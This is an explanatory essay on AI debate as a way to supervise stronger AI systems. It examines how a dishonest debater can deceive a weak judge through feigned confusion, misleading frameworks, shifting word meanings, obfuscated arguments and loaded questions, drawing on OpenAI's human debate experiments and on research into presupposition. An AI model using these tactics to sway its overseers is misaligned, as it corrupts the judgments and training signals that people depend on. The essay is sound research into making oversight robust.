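# Framing control and evasion penalties in AI debate: can a debater win by setting the terms, or lose by rejecting a loaded question?

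## What is AI debate, and how could framing or evasion spoil it?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the developers reward the winner in training. If true answers tend to win, training should produce systems that give true answers, even to questions the judge couldn't have settled alone. This could fail if debaters win or lose for reasons unrelated to the facts. One debater may set the terms in which the judge thinks about the question, or the judge may penalize a debater for rejecting a question that rests on a falsehood.

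Developers need such a method because of how they train current systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that this teaches a model to sound truthful if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. It is partly a problem about people, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, count biased, context-sensitive judgement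 and a lack of expertise among the main bottlenecks in human supervision.

### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using debate for this purpose comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. The paper starts with the observation that people can judge some tasks they can't do themselves, such as a robot's backflip. Other answers have flaws too subtle for a person to find, so another system has to point them out. The alleged flaw may not be real, which calls for a reply, and the reply may have flaws too. Continuing this exchange to its end produces a debate.

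Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides who said the most true and useful things. Because the game is zero-sum, one debater's gain is the other's loss, and neither benefits from covering for the other.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If both debaters are strong, the line of argument they choose is evidence about the lines they don't pursue, so they don't need to discuss the beaches or the price of flights. But this requires debaters to stick to their line of argument. Alice should lose if she responds to Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!"

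Debate depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and an opponent can keep asking about those facts. In an informal game at OpenAI, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. Suppose the honest player points to the cat's green eye, and the liar calls it a blade of grass. The honest player can reply that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the same small rectangle, and the liar then needs a second lie to protect the first. OpenAI's announcement of the work, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury, and concedes that people "might simply be poor judges".

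### What the theory assumes about the judge

Irving and colleagues support their hope with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The result replaces the human judge with a fast program, one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question (like n², not 2ⁿ). Alone, this program can solve the problems in the class P. If a debater gives it a solution to check, it can solve those in NP. If a second debater then attacks the solution, the first wins only if some opening move x beats every possible reply y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H is the judge. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

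Counting prime numbers shows how such a weak judge can settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes are below a trillion and how many of those are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until one number remains, after about forty splits. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction, then check whether that number is prime.

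The paper describes these arguments only as analogies. Under the theorem, one can choose a suitable judge program for any problem in PSPACE, and that program always applies the right test to the final step. The debaters' tone cannot alter the outcome, and the question keeps the same meaning throughout the debate. The theorem also assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

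Later theory drops the unlimited computing power but still idealises the judge. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theory treats human judgement as a black-box oracle, which a protocol can query but not look inside. In the paper's own protocol, Alice divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob may then dispute one of them, or object that the division is so delicate that small errors in the sub-claims would overturn the conclusion. The second option gives Bob one way to object to how Alice has divided the question. The paper proves that honest play is the best strategy for both sides, but the proof also requires that people can easily verify that the sub-claims, once answered, settle the original claim. A judge who can always do that would be hard to mislead by framing.

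Irving (2025), in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, allows for a judge who errs on at most a small fraction of questions, then explains why even this may not help. The judge might err that rarely on the questions people normally meet, but trained debaters choose what they put to the judge, and they may settle on strange questions, a large share of which the judge gets wrong.

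### Testing the judge on people

Experiments are needed to find out whether real people come close enough to the judge the theorem assumes. Irving and Askell (2019) argued this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, when no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. They proposed running debates entirely with people, two as debaters and one as judge, on questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. They expected debate to act as an amplifier, improving the judgments of biased judges who adjust once someone exposes their bias and worsening those of judges who enjoy having a bias confirmed. Their intuition was that there might be a threshold of ability below which debate does harm, but they said they did not know which side of it people are on.

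They also warned that the dishonest debaters in such experiments must be good at lying. If these debaters lie clumsily or reluctantly, the honest ones win and researchers learn little about an AI system trained to win.

In one of their informal trials, the honest debater lost because the judge misunderstood the question, before any evidence could count. Two experts debated whether two classes of problem in theoretical computer science are probably equal, in front of a layperson who said very little. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, which would have been easy to correct, and the layperson picked the liar. In a second debate, on a different question, the judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them identified the honest side. Two debates prove little, and nothing suggests that the liar planned the confusion. In OpenAI's more structured debates between people,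 in 2019 and 2020, dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one of two answers, with a 50% chance that it is the correct one, and the judge may question the adviser for as long as seems worthwhile. The adviser gets twice the space per turn that a debater gets, so the judge sees as much argument per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the judge hears from one expert it cannot trust and nobody objects. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a simpler comparison, in which the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. The gap between debate and consultancy measures how much an opponent helps the judge. An honest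 debater who cannot escape the other side's framing of the question helps less, which makes the debate more like consultancy.

### The two suspected failures

Suppose a company has two AI systems debate whether a proposed change to its customer software is safe to install. The judge is a manager who cannot read code. The change is safe, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater argues that it is unsafe. Although the change causes no data leaks, the dishonest debater asks midway through, "Which of this change's two data leaks is worse?"

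This is a loaded question. Its presupposition, the thing it takes for granted, is false. The honest debater has broadly three ways to respond.

| Response | What the honest debater might say | How it might look to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "The one in the log file, and it's minor." | Frank and helpful, and an admission that both leaks exist |
| Changing the subject | "The change passed every test and fixes a serious bug." | Slippery, with two leaks still unexplained |
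| Premise rejection | "There are no leaks. Both lines you mean write to a file that never leaves the server." | A correction, or a flat denial from someone with something to hide |

The reply in the middle row would be a dodge if the question were fair. In theory, dodging is easy to distinguish from premise rejection. A dodge avoids a question that deserves an answer, often by answering a different one, while premise rejection openly rejects an assumption in the question and explains why.

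The manager judging the debate cannot read the code, so has a harder time assessing the reply in the bottom row. If a different change really did have two leaks, the question would be fair, but a dishonest debater defending that change could give the same reply word for word. If the manager believes every such denial, a liar can escape any awkward question, but if the manager believes none of them, an honest debater has no safe reply. The manager needs evidence beyond the reply, such as a line of code that someone else can check.

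Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits not knowing something and successfully argues that nobody could be expected to know it. They added that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to plead ignorance. A debater who rejects a premise needs similar permission to make a bolder claim, that there is nothing to know. They also suggest that judges punish a misleading move once the opponent has exposed it, which would count against the debater who asked the loaded question, provided the manager believes the exposure. But they want a debater who abandons a line of argument to lose, and one who will not discuss which leak is worse can appear to have done that.

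A frame is a way of describing and dividing up a question that determines which considerations seem relevant. A debater has framing control when they get the judge to decide within their frame. This does no harm when the honest debater has it. It is a failure when the judge reaches a wrong verdict within the frame but would have reached the right one from the same evidence under a neutral description. In the example, the manager ranks leaks instead of asking whether any exist. Framing control doesn't require a false statement. The dishonest debater could describe the choice as "whether to gamble with customers' data", which would keep the manager from considering the bug that stays unfixed if the company does nothing.

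An evasion penalty is the credibility or reward a debater loses for not answering directly, whether or not the refusal was justified. Some penalty is useful, because without one a liar could dodge any question freely. But a judge fails when it penalizes a debater for rightly rejecting a question's premise. A judge should therefore be assessed on how much more it penalizes dodges than justified refusals. A judge can wrongly penalize a refusal even when nobody is trying to control the framing. For example, the manager might misread an earlier statement and ask about the two leaks in good faith.

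Both failures would be cases of judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for AI systems learning to exploit the biases and prior beliefs that people judge by. The 2018 paper's one machine experiment shows on a small scale how lies can concentrate where a judge is weak. Two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier acting as judge. The classifier's mistakes were scattered across the digits when the pixels were random, but when a dishonest player chose half of them, the successful lies clustered around 8 and 9, the digits this judge was easiest to fool about. Debate still raised accuracy overall, from 59.4% to 88.9%, though nobody in the game could misreport a pixel or dispute the question.

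### Why the verdict matters twice

The manager's verdict is first a decision about whether to release the change. A wrong verdict means the company holds back a safe change, which is a nuisance, or, in the case with real leaks, exposes customers' data.

The verdict also serves as a training signal, which is its main use in current work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) train a single model to play both sides before a weaker AI judge: a proposer that solves a mathematics problem and a critic that attacks the solution. In a post on the same work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first answer once the system is in use, and discard the rest of the debate. They also accept that the critic may lie, since its job is to attack as hard as possible. The critic therefore breaks no rule by asking a question with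 a false premise, and only the proposer's reply and the judge's good sense can keep that question from distorting the verdict.

An evasion penalty can do damage in training without changing any verdict. Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times and reward each debater with its share of the votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the honest debater in the software case would normally win seven votes but loses two of them by rejecting the premise. The majority still says the change is safe, so nobody reviewing the verdicts would see a problem. But the honest debater's reward has dropped from 0.875 to 0.625, and the reward for asking the loaded question has tripled from 0.125 to 0.375. If naming one of the imaginary leaks and calling it minor would have kept six votes, for a reward of 0.75, training favours that reply over the true one. Because one model plays both parts, it would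 be learning both to ask loaded questions and to accept their premises.

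## What went wrong when people first tried structured debates?

A team at OpenAI saw both failures in the second half of 2019, when it ran debates between people to test whether the 2018 proposal would work. *Writeup*, published by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues in February 2020, describes dishonest debaters who evaded questions and others who won by getting the judge to break the problem down in a misleading way.

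The debaters understood physics, and the judge knew little about it. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, L. C. Epstein's book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but chose physics because the judge would have to reason with unfamiliar concepts.

The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They originally planned to have debaters alternate statements of up to 350 characters and to have many online workers judge the transcripts. They would then compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing, or who had seen a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the debates still didn't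 work reliably with smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and who spent about an hour on the task.

From then on, the team mostly ran debates, largely among themselves, looked for what had gone wrong, changed the rules and tried again. On at least one question, Barnes played both sides. The published accounts therefore use "often" and "frequently" instead of rates, and they don't show how many debates the honest side lost to evasion or framing. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work. The work is good evidence that certain tactics exist and can beat an attentive judge, but we can't infer much from it about how common they would be.

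### Playing for time

In the early debates, both sides could write whatever they liked. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or complain that it was too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. In theory, the debaters should narrow the dispute until the judge can check one small point, but in many debates they just restated the best part of their case. Barnes and colleagues say that the dishonest debater often gained control of the "narrative flow" and steered it away from the weak parts of the argument.

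One of their examples comes from a puzzle about icebergs melting in baths that are full to the brim. The first iceberg contains an air bubble, the second a pocket of unfrozen water, and the third a railway spike. A Physics Forums user called neorich reports the book's answer, which is that the first two baths stay exactly full and the level in the third falls. A floating object displaces its own weight of water. The meltwater weighs the same as the ice, so it exactly fills the space that the iceberg took up below the waterline. The level falls in the third bath because the spike sinks, and a sunken spike displaces less water than the iceberg had to displace to support the spike's weight.

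The honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater responded by asking what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, and then asked why the honest debater had given the same answer for two of the icebergs when their densities were different. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to stall, and added the last question to try to take control of the debate.

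The reply works because a sincere person could have written the same thing. Asking what a vague phrase means is normally good practice. A physicist can see that the clarification makes no difference here, because floating ice leaves the level unchanged whatever its density, but a judge who doesn't already know the physics can't. The counter-question is also fair, and an honest debater who stops to answer it has stopped pressing their own question.

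### True claims in a misleading framework

Barnes and colleagues list framing control as a separate problem. The dishonest debater often divided the problem up in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within that framework. If the dishonest debater did this compellingly, the honest one spent the debate attacking that framework. These debates seemed to go worse than those in which the honest debater built a case.

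The forum post by neorich, who wasn't trying to deceive anyone, is a good illustration. Neorich reasons that air has weight, so an iceberg with a bubble in it must displace slightly more water than the ice alone would. When the iceberg melts, the air escapes and only the ice turns into bathwater. Neorich concludes that the water level must fall and that the book must be wrong.

The trapped air does have weight, it does escape, and only the ice turns into water. Someone who has agreed to settle the matter by adding up what is inside the iceberg can check these three facts and find nothing wrong. But the sum leaves out the air outside the iceberg, which buoys up the exposed part by slightly more than the air in the bubble weighs (if the bubble is at ordinary pressure). The book's solution is to move the bubble to the top of the iceberg, which changes no weights, and then pop it, which leaves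 an ordinary iceberg. The honest debater has to persuade the judge that the sum is incomplete, or that there is a better way to think about the puzzle, and both are harder than catching a false statement.

### The displacement of the iceberg

When the team made debaters commit to specific claims, the debaters began to exploit ambiguous words. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that an iceberg sinks lower when air escapes from it, so it displaces more water and the water spills over.

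Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ice weighs 900 grams, so the iceberg displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water. The bubble accounts for 200 of those and the ice for the other 700. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the iceberg settles until 900 cubic centimetres of ice are underwater. The ice alone now displaces 200 cubic centimetres more than before, but the whole iceberg, counting any air inside it, still displaces 900, so nothing spills.

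If the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater can say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which makes the claim true. If the honest debater disputes that the water would spill, the dishonest debater can say that "the iceberg" meant the whole object, because a rise in its total displacement would make the bath overflow. Either defence sounds fine to a judge who sees only that part of the debate. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

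Explaining the switch to the judge sometimes worked, but not reliably. A debater had only 250 characters for a whole argument, and "displacement" could mean a volume or a weight, of air or of water. The judge also couldn't simply rule against whoever was ambiguous, because, as Barnes and colleagues note, the honest debater will inevitably say ambiguous things too. A penalty for ambiguity, like one for evasion, can therefore punish a debater who has done nothing wrong.

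### Changing the rules

The 2020 rules countered evasion with recursion: each new round is entirely about one disputed point from the last, which leaves debaters no other subject to switch to. In a round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and then object to each other's. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round is about one of the challenged objections. This continues until the debate reaches a fixed depth or nobody has anything left to challenge. The judge decides the entire debate on the final round. Judges had five minutes for that round when Barnes advertised for skilled deceivers in August 2020, in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*.

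Someone still has to choose which objection to pursue. A judge could only guess, because a layperson can't tell which of two physicists is right when each says the other is mistaken. At first the team let the dishonest debater choose, as a deliberately harsh test. By the time of Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* in December 2020, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to make the choice. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is earns those points back by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who keeps searching a sound argument for flaws loses points each time and never recovers them.

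To deal with framing control, the team had both debaters write at the same time, so the dishonest debater could no longer set the framework by going first. Each debater had to make a positive case and could attack the other's. The judge would always have the honest debater's breakdown to compare with the dishonest one. But the rule doesn't help the judge tell which breakdown is better, and the researchers don't report testing it separately from their other changes.

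Cross-examination was introduced to stop debaters from changing what their terms meant, and Barnes told Filan it was the rule she was most pleased with. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy and show the judge its answer. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy has seen nothing since the statement, so it can't choose a meaning to suit whichever part of the argument is under attack.

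If the copy answers that it meant only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers that it meant both, the honest debater points out that the air escapes rather than sinking lower. If the copy answers differently on different tries, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. The rules let the questioner try about ten times and pick which answer to show.

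Nobody can copy a person, so the human debates only approximated this. If an answer surprised the questioner, the players went back to the original statement, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This required good faith from both players. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long to check, but the proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

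The team's next change, which bears directly on loaded questions, was to ask judges which of two answers to a question was better. Judges had been deciding whether claims were true, and Barnes and Christiano found that this wasn't always clear. Their example is "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so it is wrong to call the sentence true, but calling it false can suggest a king with hair. Under the new rules, each debater poses subquestions and answers them, and the opponent can propose a different answer to any of them. If one debater answers "yes" or "no" to "Is the King of France bald?", the other can answer "France has no king".

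However, "better" is a looser standard than "true". Barnes told Filan that it soon brings in the judge's preferences and even ethics, since a debater can argue that an answer is better because of what will happen if the judge picks it.

Recursion had also made misleading frameworks harder to challenge. If every claim in an argument is true, an honest debater who has to dispute one of them will lose. Barnes and Christiano gave debaters an extra question they could choose to pursue in every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? They call this meta-debate. An honest debater could respond to neorich's argument by accepting that the trapped air has weight and escapes, and arguing only that these facts don't determine the water level.

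The debaters were also sometimes unsure what a puzzle meant, so the team added a neutral question-definer they could ask. The definer knows about as much physics as the judge and never sees the debate. They can read other puzzles from the book to learn which simplifications are usual, but they can't see the answer to the one under debate. A definer might rule that the weight of air doesn't count, which would end neorich's objection. These rulings stop a debater from redefining the original question halfway through, but they don't cover the questions debaters ask each other, where a debater can still slip in a false premise.

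Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed the ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point. The published support for this is a set of arguments and worked examples. In August 2020 the team was still looking for outsiders to attack the rules and planned to start with a small pilot.

### Flaws that nobody can find

All these rules assume that the honest debater knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes found a case where this assumption fails while debating both sides of a puzzle about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that, without friction, both jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one jet goes further, and the honest side could not point to the mistake.

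Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and describe how to make one. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these must be wrong, since a true statement can't imply a false one, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then splits each part again in a similar way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, and only one is false. An honest debater who has to choose at random will almost certainly miss it.

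The team believed it could construct such arguments for every physics question it had studied. Barnes was more cautious when speaking to Filan, saying the team had not robustly shown this by experiment. The judge can't reject an argument just for being long and fragile, because honest arguments can be too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proved in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that later protocols offer a partial remedy when arguments survive small errors in their parts. Li and colleagues then showed that nobody can do much better while treating human judgement as a black box.

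An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can truthfully say only that it contains a mistake they can't find. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and to the judge both seem to be avoiding the details.

### "Framed in the wrong way"

Cross-examination is meant to force a debater to take a position, and Barnes and colleagues considered what would happen if a dishonest debater refused. Suppose the honest debater asks whether some claim C is true. The dishonest debater replies that C "is framed in the wrong way", and that it isn't really correct to call it true or false. The team argued that this debater shouldn't then be able to use C to advance their case, because the honest debater can show the judge that reply.

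This sanction wouldn't hurt an honest debater who gave the same reply, because someone who really thinks C is badly framed doesn't need to rely on it. The harsher sanction appears in the iceberg example. If the dishonest debater won't say which meaning of "displacement" they intended, or says that neither option is correct, the honest debater can rephrase the question to address the objection. The team hoped that the honest debater could then quote the response to show that the opponent was being unhelpful and evasive.

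In that example, the dishonest debater is always the one who refuses, but either side can cross-examine. Suppose the dishonest debater asks, "Does the iceberg displace more water in total because the air leaves or because the ice sinks?" The correct reply is "neither", since the total doesn't change. But the team expected an evader to give the same reply, so the dishonest debater can quote it as an evasion. Under the debate's instructions, the judge should assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, and a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that they did either. A judge who mistakes a correct refusal for an attempt to mislead could therefore decide the whole debate on it.

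Rephrasing can remove the fault in a question, but it gives the honest debater little protection because the questioner does the rewording. A dishonest questioner can keep the premise ("How much more water does it displace once the air has gone?"), collect another refusal each time, and then show the judge whichever of the ten or so answers looks worst. The honest debater's best defence is to give the reason for refusing every time. "Neither. It weighs the same as before, so it displaces the same amount of water" uses less than half of the 200 characters allowed. If every copy answers like that, the questioner has no bad answer to pick. But the team had already found it very hard to pin down an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, so on harder subjects the reason may not fit.

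A commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues proposed a version in which a debater loses outright for answering a yes-or-no question differently from a teammate who has seen only the earlier notes. The commenter noticed the related danger that an opponent could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant that two honest people might well disagree. A loaded question would work just as well, since neither yes nor no is right.

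Asking which answer is better protects the honest debater more than rephrasing does. If the loaded question is one of the dishonest debater's own subquestions, that debater has to answer it too. The honest debater can offer "neither, the total doesn't change" as a rival answer, and the next round can examine whether the total changes. In cross-examination, though, the person asking doesn't have to answer. The honest debater could object once the opponent showed the exchange to the judge. But under the first set of rules, the dishonest debater chose which challenged objection to pursue, and could choose a different one. Under the later rules, the honest debater can put up a stake to pursue the objection, and gets it back only by winning the point.

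Meta-debate lets the honest debater argue that the question was bad and that refusing it is no evidence against their answer. That should work in the iceberg example, where the reason is short and a layperson can follow it. But Barnes and Christiano give no example of an honest player escaping a loaded question this way, and some good reasons for rejecting a frame are much harder to explain. Barnes described one such case to Filan. One debater insists on analysing a physics problem through conservation of energy and the other through forces, and each can only say that their approach has worked better on the problems they have tried. Meta-debate lets them argue about this, but it doesn't give the judge a way to settle it. The expert who is right about the frame may have a good reason for refusing to answer within the other one but be unable to prove it, so the judge has little to go on except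 how the refusal sounds.

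## Why is there no safe direct answer to a loaded question?

In the software debate, the dishonest debater asks which of the change's two data leaks is worse. Neither leak exists, but the honest debater would admit to both by naming the one in the log file, naming the other, or saying they're equally bad. Any answer to the question as asked would therefore help the dishonest debater.

The words "this change's two data leaks" carry the false presupposition. Walton (1999), in *The Fallacy of Many Questions*, defines a question's presupposition as a proposition that the questioner presumes the respondent will accept, and that any direct answer commits the respondent to. The opponent can then use that commitment, as an example from Pilgram and Polcar (2007), in *Questioning the fallacy of many questions*, shows. A speaker claims always to have treated their spouse well, and an opponent asks,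 "Have you stopped beating your spouse?" Both "yes" and "no" imply past beatings, which contradict the claim, and the speaker can't take the answer back. Likewise, answering "the one in the log file" gives the dishonest debater a line to quote against the claim that the change is safe.

### Why "no" leaves the premise standing

Suppose the dishonest debater asks a yes-or-no question instead: "Is the leak in the log file the worse one?" The honest debater can't just say no. We can see why from the King of France example, which Barnes and Christiano used to explain their rule change.

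Bertrand Russell, in *On Denoting* (1905), started from the rule of logic that either a statement or its denial must be true. By that rule, either "The present King of France is bald" or "The present King of France ..." should be true. But a King of France wouldn't appear on a list of all the bald things or on a list of all the things that aren't bald. Russell resolved this by reading the first sentence as "France has exactly one king, and he is bald", which is false because France has no king. The second sentence can mean either that France has a king who isn't bald, which is also false, or that it is false that France has a bald king, which is true.

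The honest debater's "no" has the same two readings. It can mean that the other leak is worse, or that there is no leak in the log file. Only the second is true, but a manager who has just heard about two leaks will probably take it to mean the first.

P. F. Strawson rejected Russell's analysis in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), he thought that a sentence about the King of France can be neither true nor false. Cohen's (2008) lecture notes on Strawson explain that a speaker who fails to pick anyone out hasn't said anything about anyone, and so hasn't said anything false. On this view, neither yes nor no is a true answer, so an honest debater can't satisfy a judge who insists on one of them. On Russell's view, "no" can be true, but only if the judge interprets it correctly.

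Linguists use negation to detect presuppositions. In the encyclopedia's example, "It's the knave that stole the tarts" implies that there is a knave and that he did something illegal. "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" no longer implies that he did anything illegal, but it still implies that there is a knave. So does the question "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" Similarly, a debater can say that the leak in the log file is worse, isn't worse or may be worse, and each answer still implies that there is a leak.

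To remove a loaded question's presupposition, the debater has to deny it outright, as in "The leak in the log file isn't worse, because there is no leak." Linguists call this presupposition-denying negation. It works, but it takes more words than "no", and the judge may take it for a refusal to answer because it rejects the question's premise.

Loaded questions can also be hard to notice because ordinary words carry presuppositions. The encyclopedia's many examples include "stop", "know", "before" and "the". Answering either yes or no to "Does the company know that this file is public?" suggests that the file is public, even though the question seems to be about the company.

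### How a false premise becomes shared

So far this explains what the honest debater concedes, but not why the judge would come to believe in the leaks when the dishonest debater never claimed they exist.

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, describes conversation as relying on propositions that everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation, believes everyone else accepts, and so on. To presuppose something is to treat it as part of that common ground. In his example, Alice tells Bob she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob, who may not have known she had a sister, objects that the sister can take a bus. He has rejected Alice's reason for missing the meeting, but both now take it for granted that she has a sister.

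An honest debater can easily do what Bob did. The debater may mean "The leak in the log file can't expose anything important" as a strong objection, but it only disputes how bad the leak is.

Stalnaker explains Bob's reaction partly by the fact that Alice would know whether she has a sister. Both debaters know the code, but one of them may be lying, so the manager should be slower than Bob to accept what a debater takes for granted. The danger is much greater once the honest debater has argued only about how bad the leaks are, because two opposed experts then both treat the leaks as real, which would normally be good evidence that they are.

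People also let false premises pass on purpose. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because they are talking about the man, not his drink. An honest debater with 250 characters left might also let a false premise pass to make a more important point. This does no harm between Alice and Bob, but in a debate the manager is listening too, and can't tell whether the debater believes the premise or is only letting it go.

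David Lewis named this process accommodation in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). If someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition "springs into existence" unless someone objects. People tend to adjust the conversational score so that whatever someone has just said counts as acceptable. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and his walking there doesn't turn three balls into four. Lewis also saw that two debaters could compete this way, each trying to get the other to presuppose parts of his own case.

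Changing the subject doesn't help the honest debater either, because of Lewis's condition about objecting. If the debater replies that the change passed every test, nobody has objected to the two leaks, so they are still taken for granted. Of the debater's three possible responses, only rejecting the premise prevents this.

According to the encyclopedia, accommodation works only when the new information isn't contentious or otherwise remarkable. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter tells her father that she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle next week. A father who hadn't known about any fiancé would want to talk about that first. Similarly, a manager who had heard nothing about two data leaks ought to stop the debate and ask about them. A skilled dishonest debater would therefore choose a less surprising premise.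 "How often does the server send out that log file?" presupposes that the file leaves the server. The honest debater needs to deny this, but a manager who can't read code has no reason to find it surprising.

### What leading questions do to memory

Stalnaker and Lewis describe what people in a conversation treat as settled. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report*, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus (1975) tested whether people later remember things they had encountered only as presuppositions. Across four experiments, 490 people watched short films and answered questions about them.

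Loftus showed 150 students a film of a car accident and then asked them ten questions. For half of them, one question was how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn while traveling along the country road", though the film contained no barn. The other half got the same question without the barn. When asked a week later whether they had seen a barn, 17.3% of the students whose question had mentioned one said yes, compared with 2.7% of the others.

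This could have happened simply because the word "barn" stuck in people's minds, so Loftus ran a further experiment to check. Another 150 students watched a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. All of them answered 40 filler questions. One group of 50 also answered five direct questions about things that weren't in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" A second group met the same five things as presuppositions, as in "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The third group answered only the fillers. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions, and the students wrongly said yes this often on average:

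| What the student had answered a week earlier | Wrong "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Filler questions only | 8.4% |
| Fillers and direct questions | 15.6% |
| Fillers and questions with false presuppositions | 29.2% |

The difference between the first two groups wasn't statistically significant, but the presuppositions had a clear effect. The largest error was about the carriage, which a man was pushing. Among students who had answered a question about "the woman who was pushing the carriage", 54% later reported seeing a woman. In the group that was asked only filler questions, 26% did, so the false premise probably worked best where people's memories were already poor.

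Presuppositions also changed the numbers people remembered. Forty students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class, and then were asked whether the leader of "the four" or "the twelve" demonstrators was male. A week later, those asked about four remembered 6.40 demonstrators on average, and those asked about twelve remembered 8.85. The gap remained when Loftus left out everyone who had repeated the number in their question. True presuppositions had an effect as well. In the remaining experiment, the film did show a stop sign, and 53% of students said they had seen it if an earlier question had mentioned it, compared with 35% of those whose question hadn't.

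A manager who reads a long exchange about "the two leaks" could similarly get the impression that someone had found two leaks. The judges in OpenAI's human debates already had trouble keeping track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. However, Loftus studied students who had watched a film, not judges of an argument, and they had no reason to distrust her questions. She hid the false premises among filler questions, and nobody told the students that there was no barn. A manager knows that one debater may be lying and can reread the transcript. But the students could check the barn against their memory of the film, whereas the manager was never able to read the code. The experiments are therefore good evidence about false premises that the honest debater lets pass, but much weaker evidence about ones the honest debater rejects at once.

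More than four in five of the students whose question had mentioned the barn resisted the suggestion and didn't report seeing it. In a debate, however, a small shift can change the verdict if the judge is close to undecided.

### When a question is unfair

Textbooks on reasoning call the use of such questions the fallacy of many questions, or of the complex question. Walton's main example is "When did you stop cheating on your income tax returns?" The question is a trap for someone who has never cheated, but a lawyer can reasonably ask it of a witness who has already admitted in court to cheating. The manager therefore can't identify a loaded question from its wording alone.

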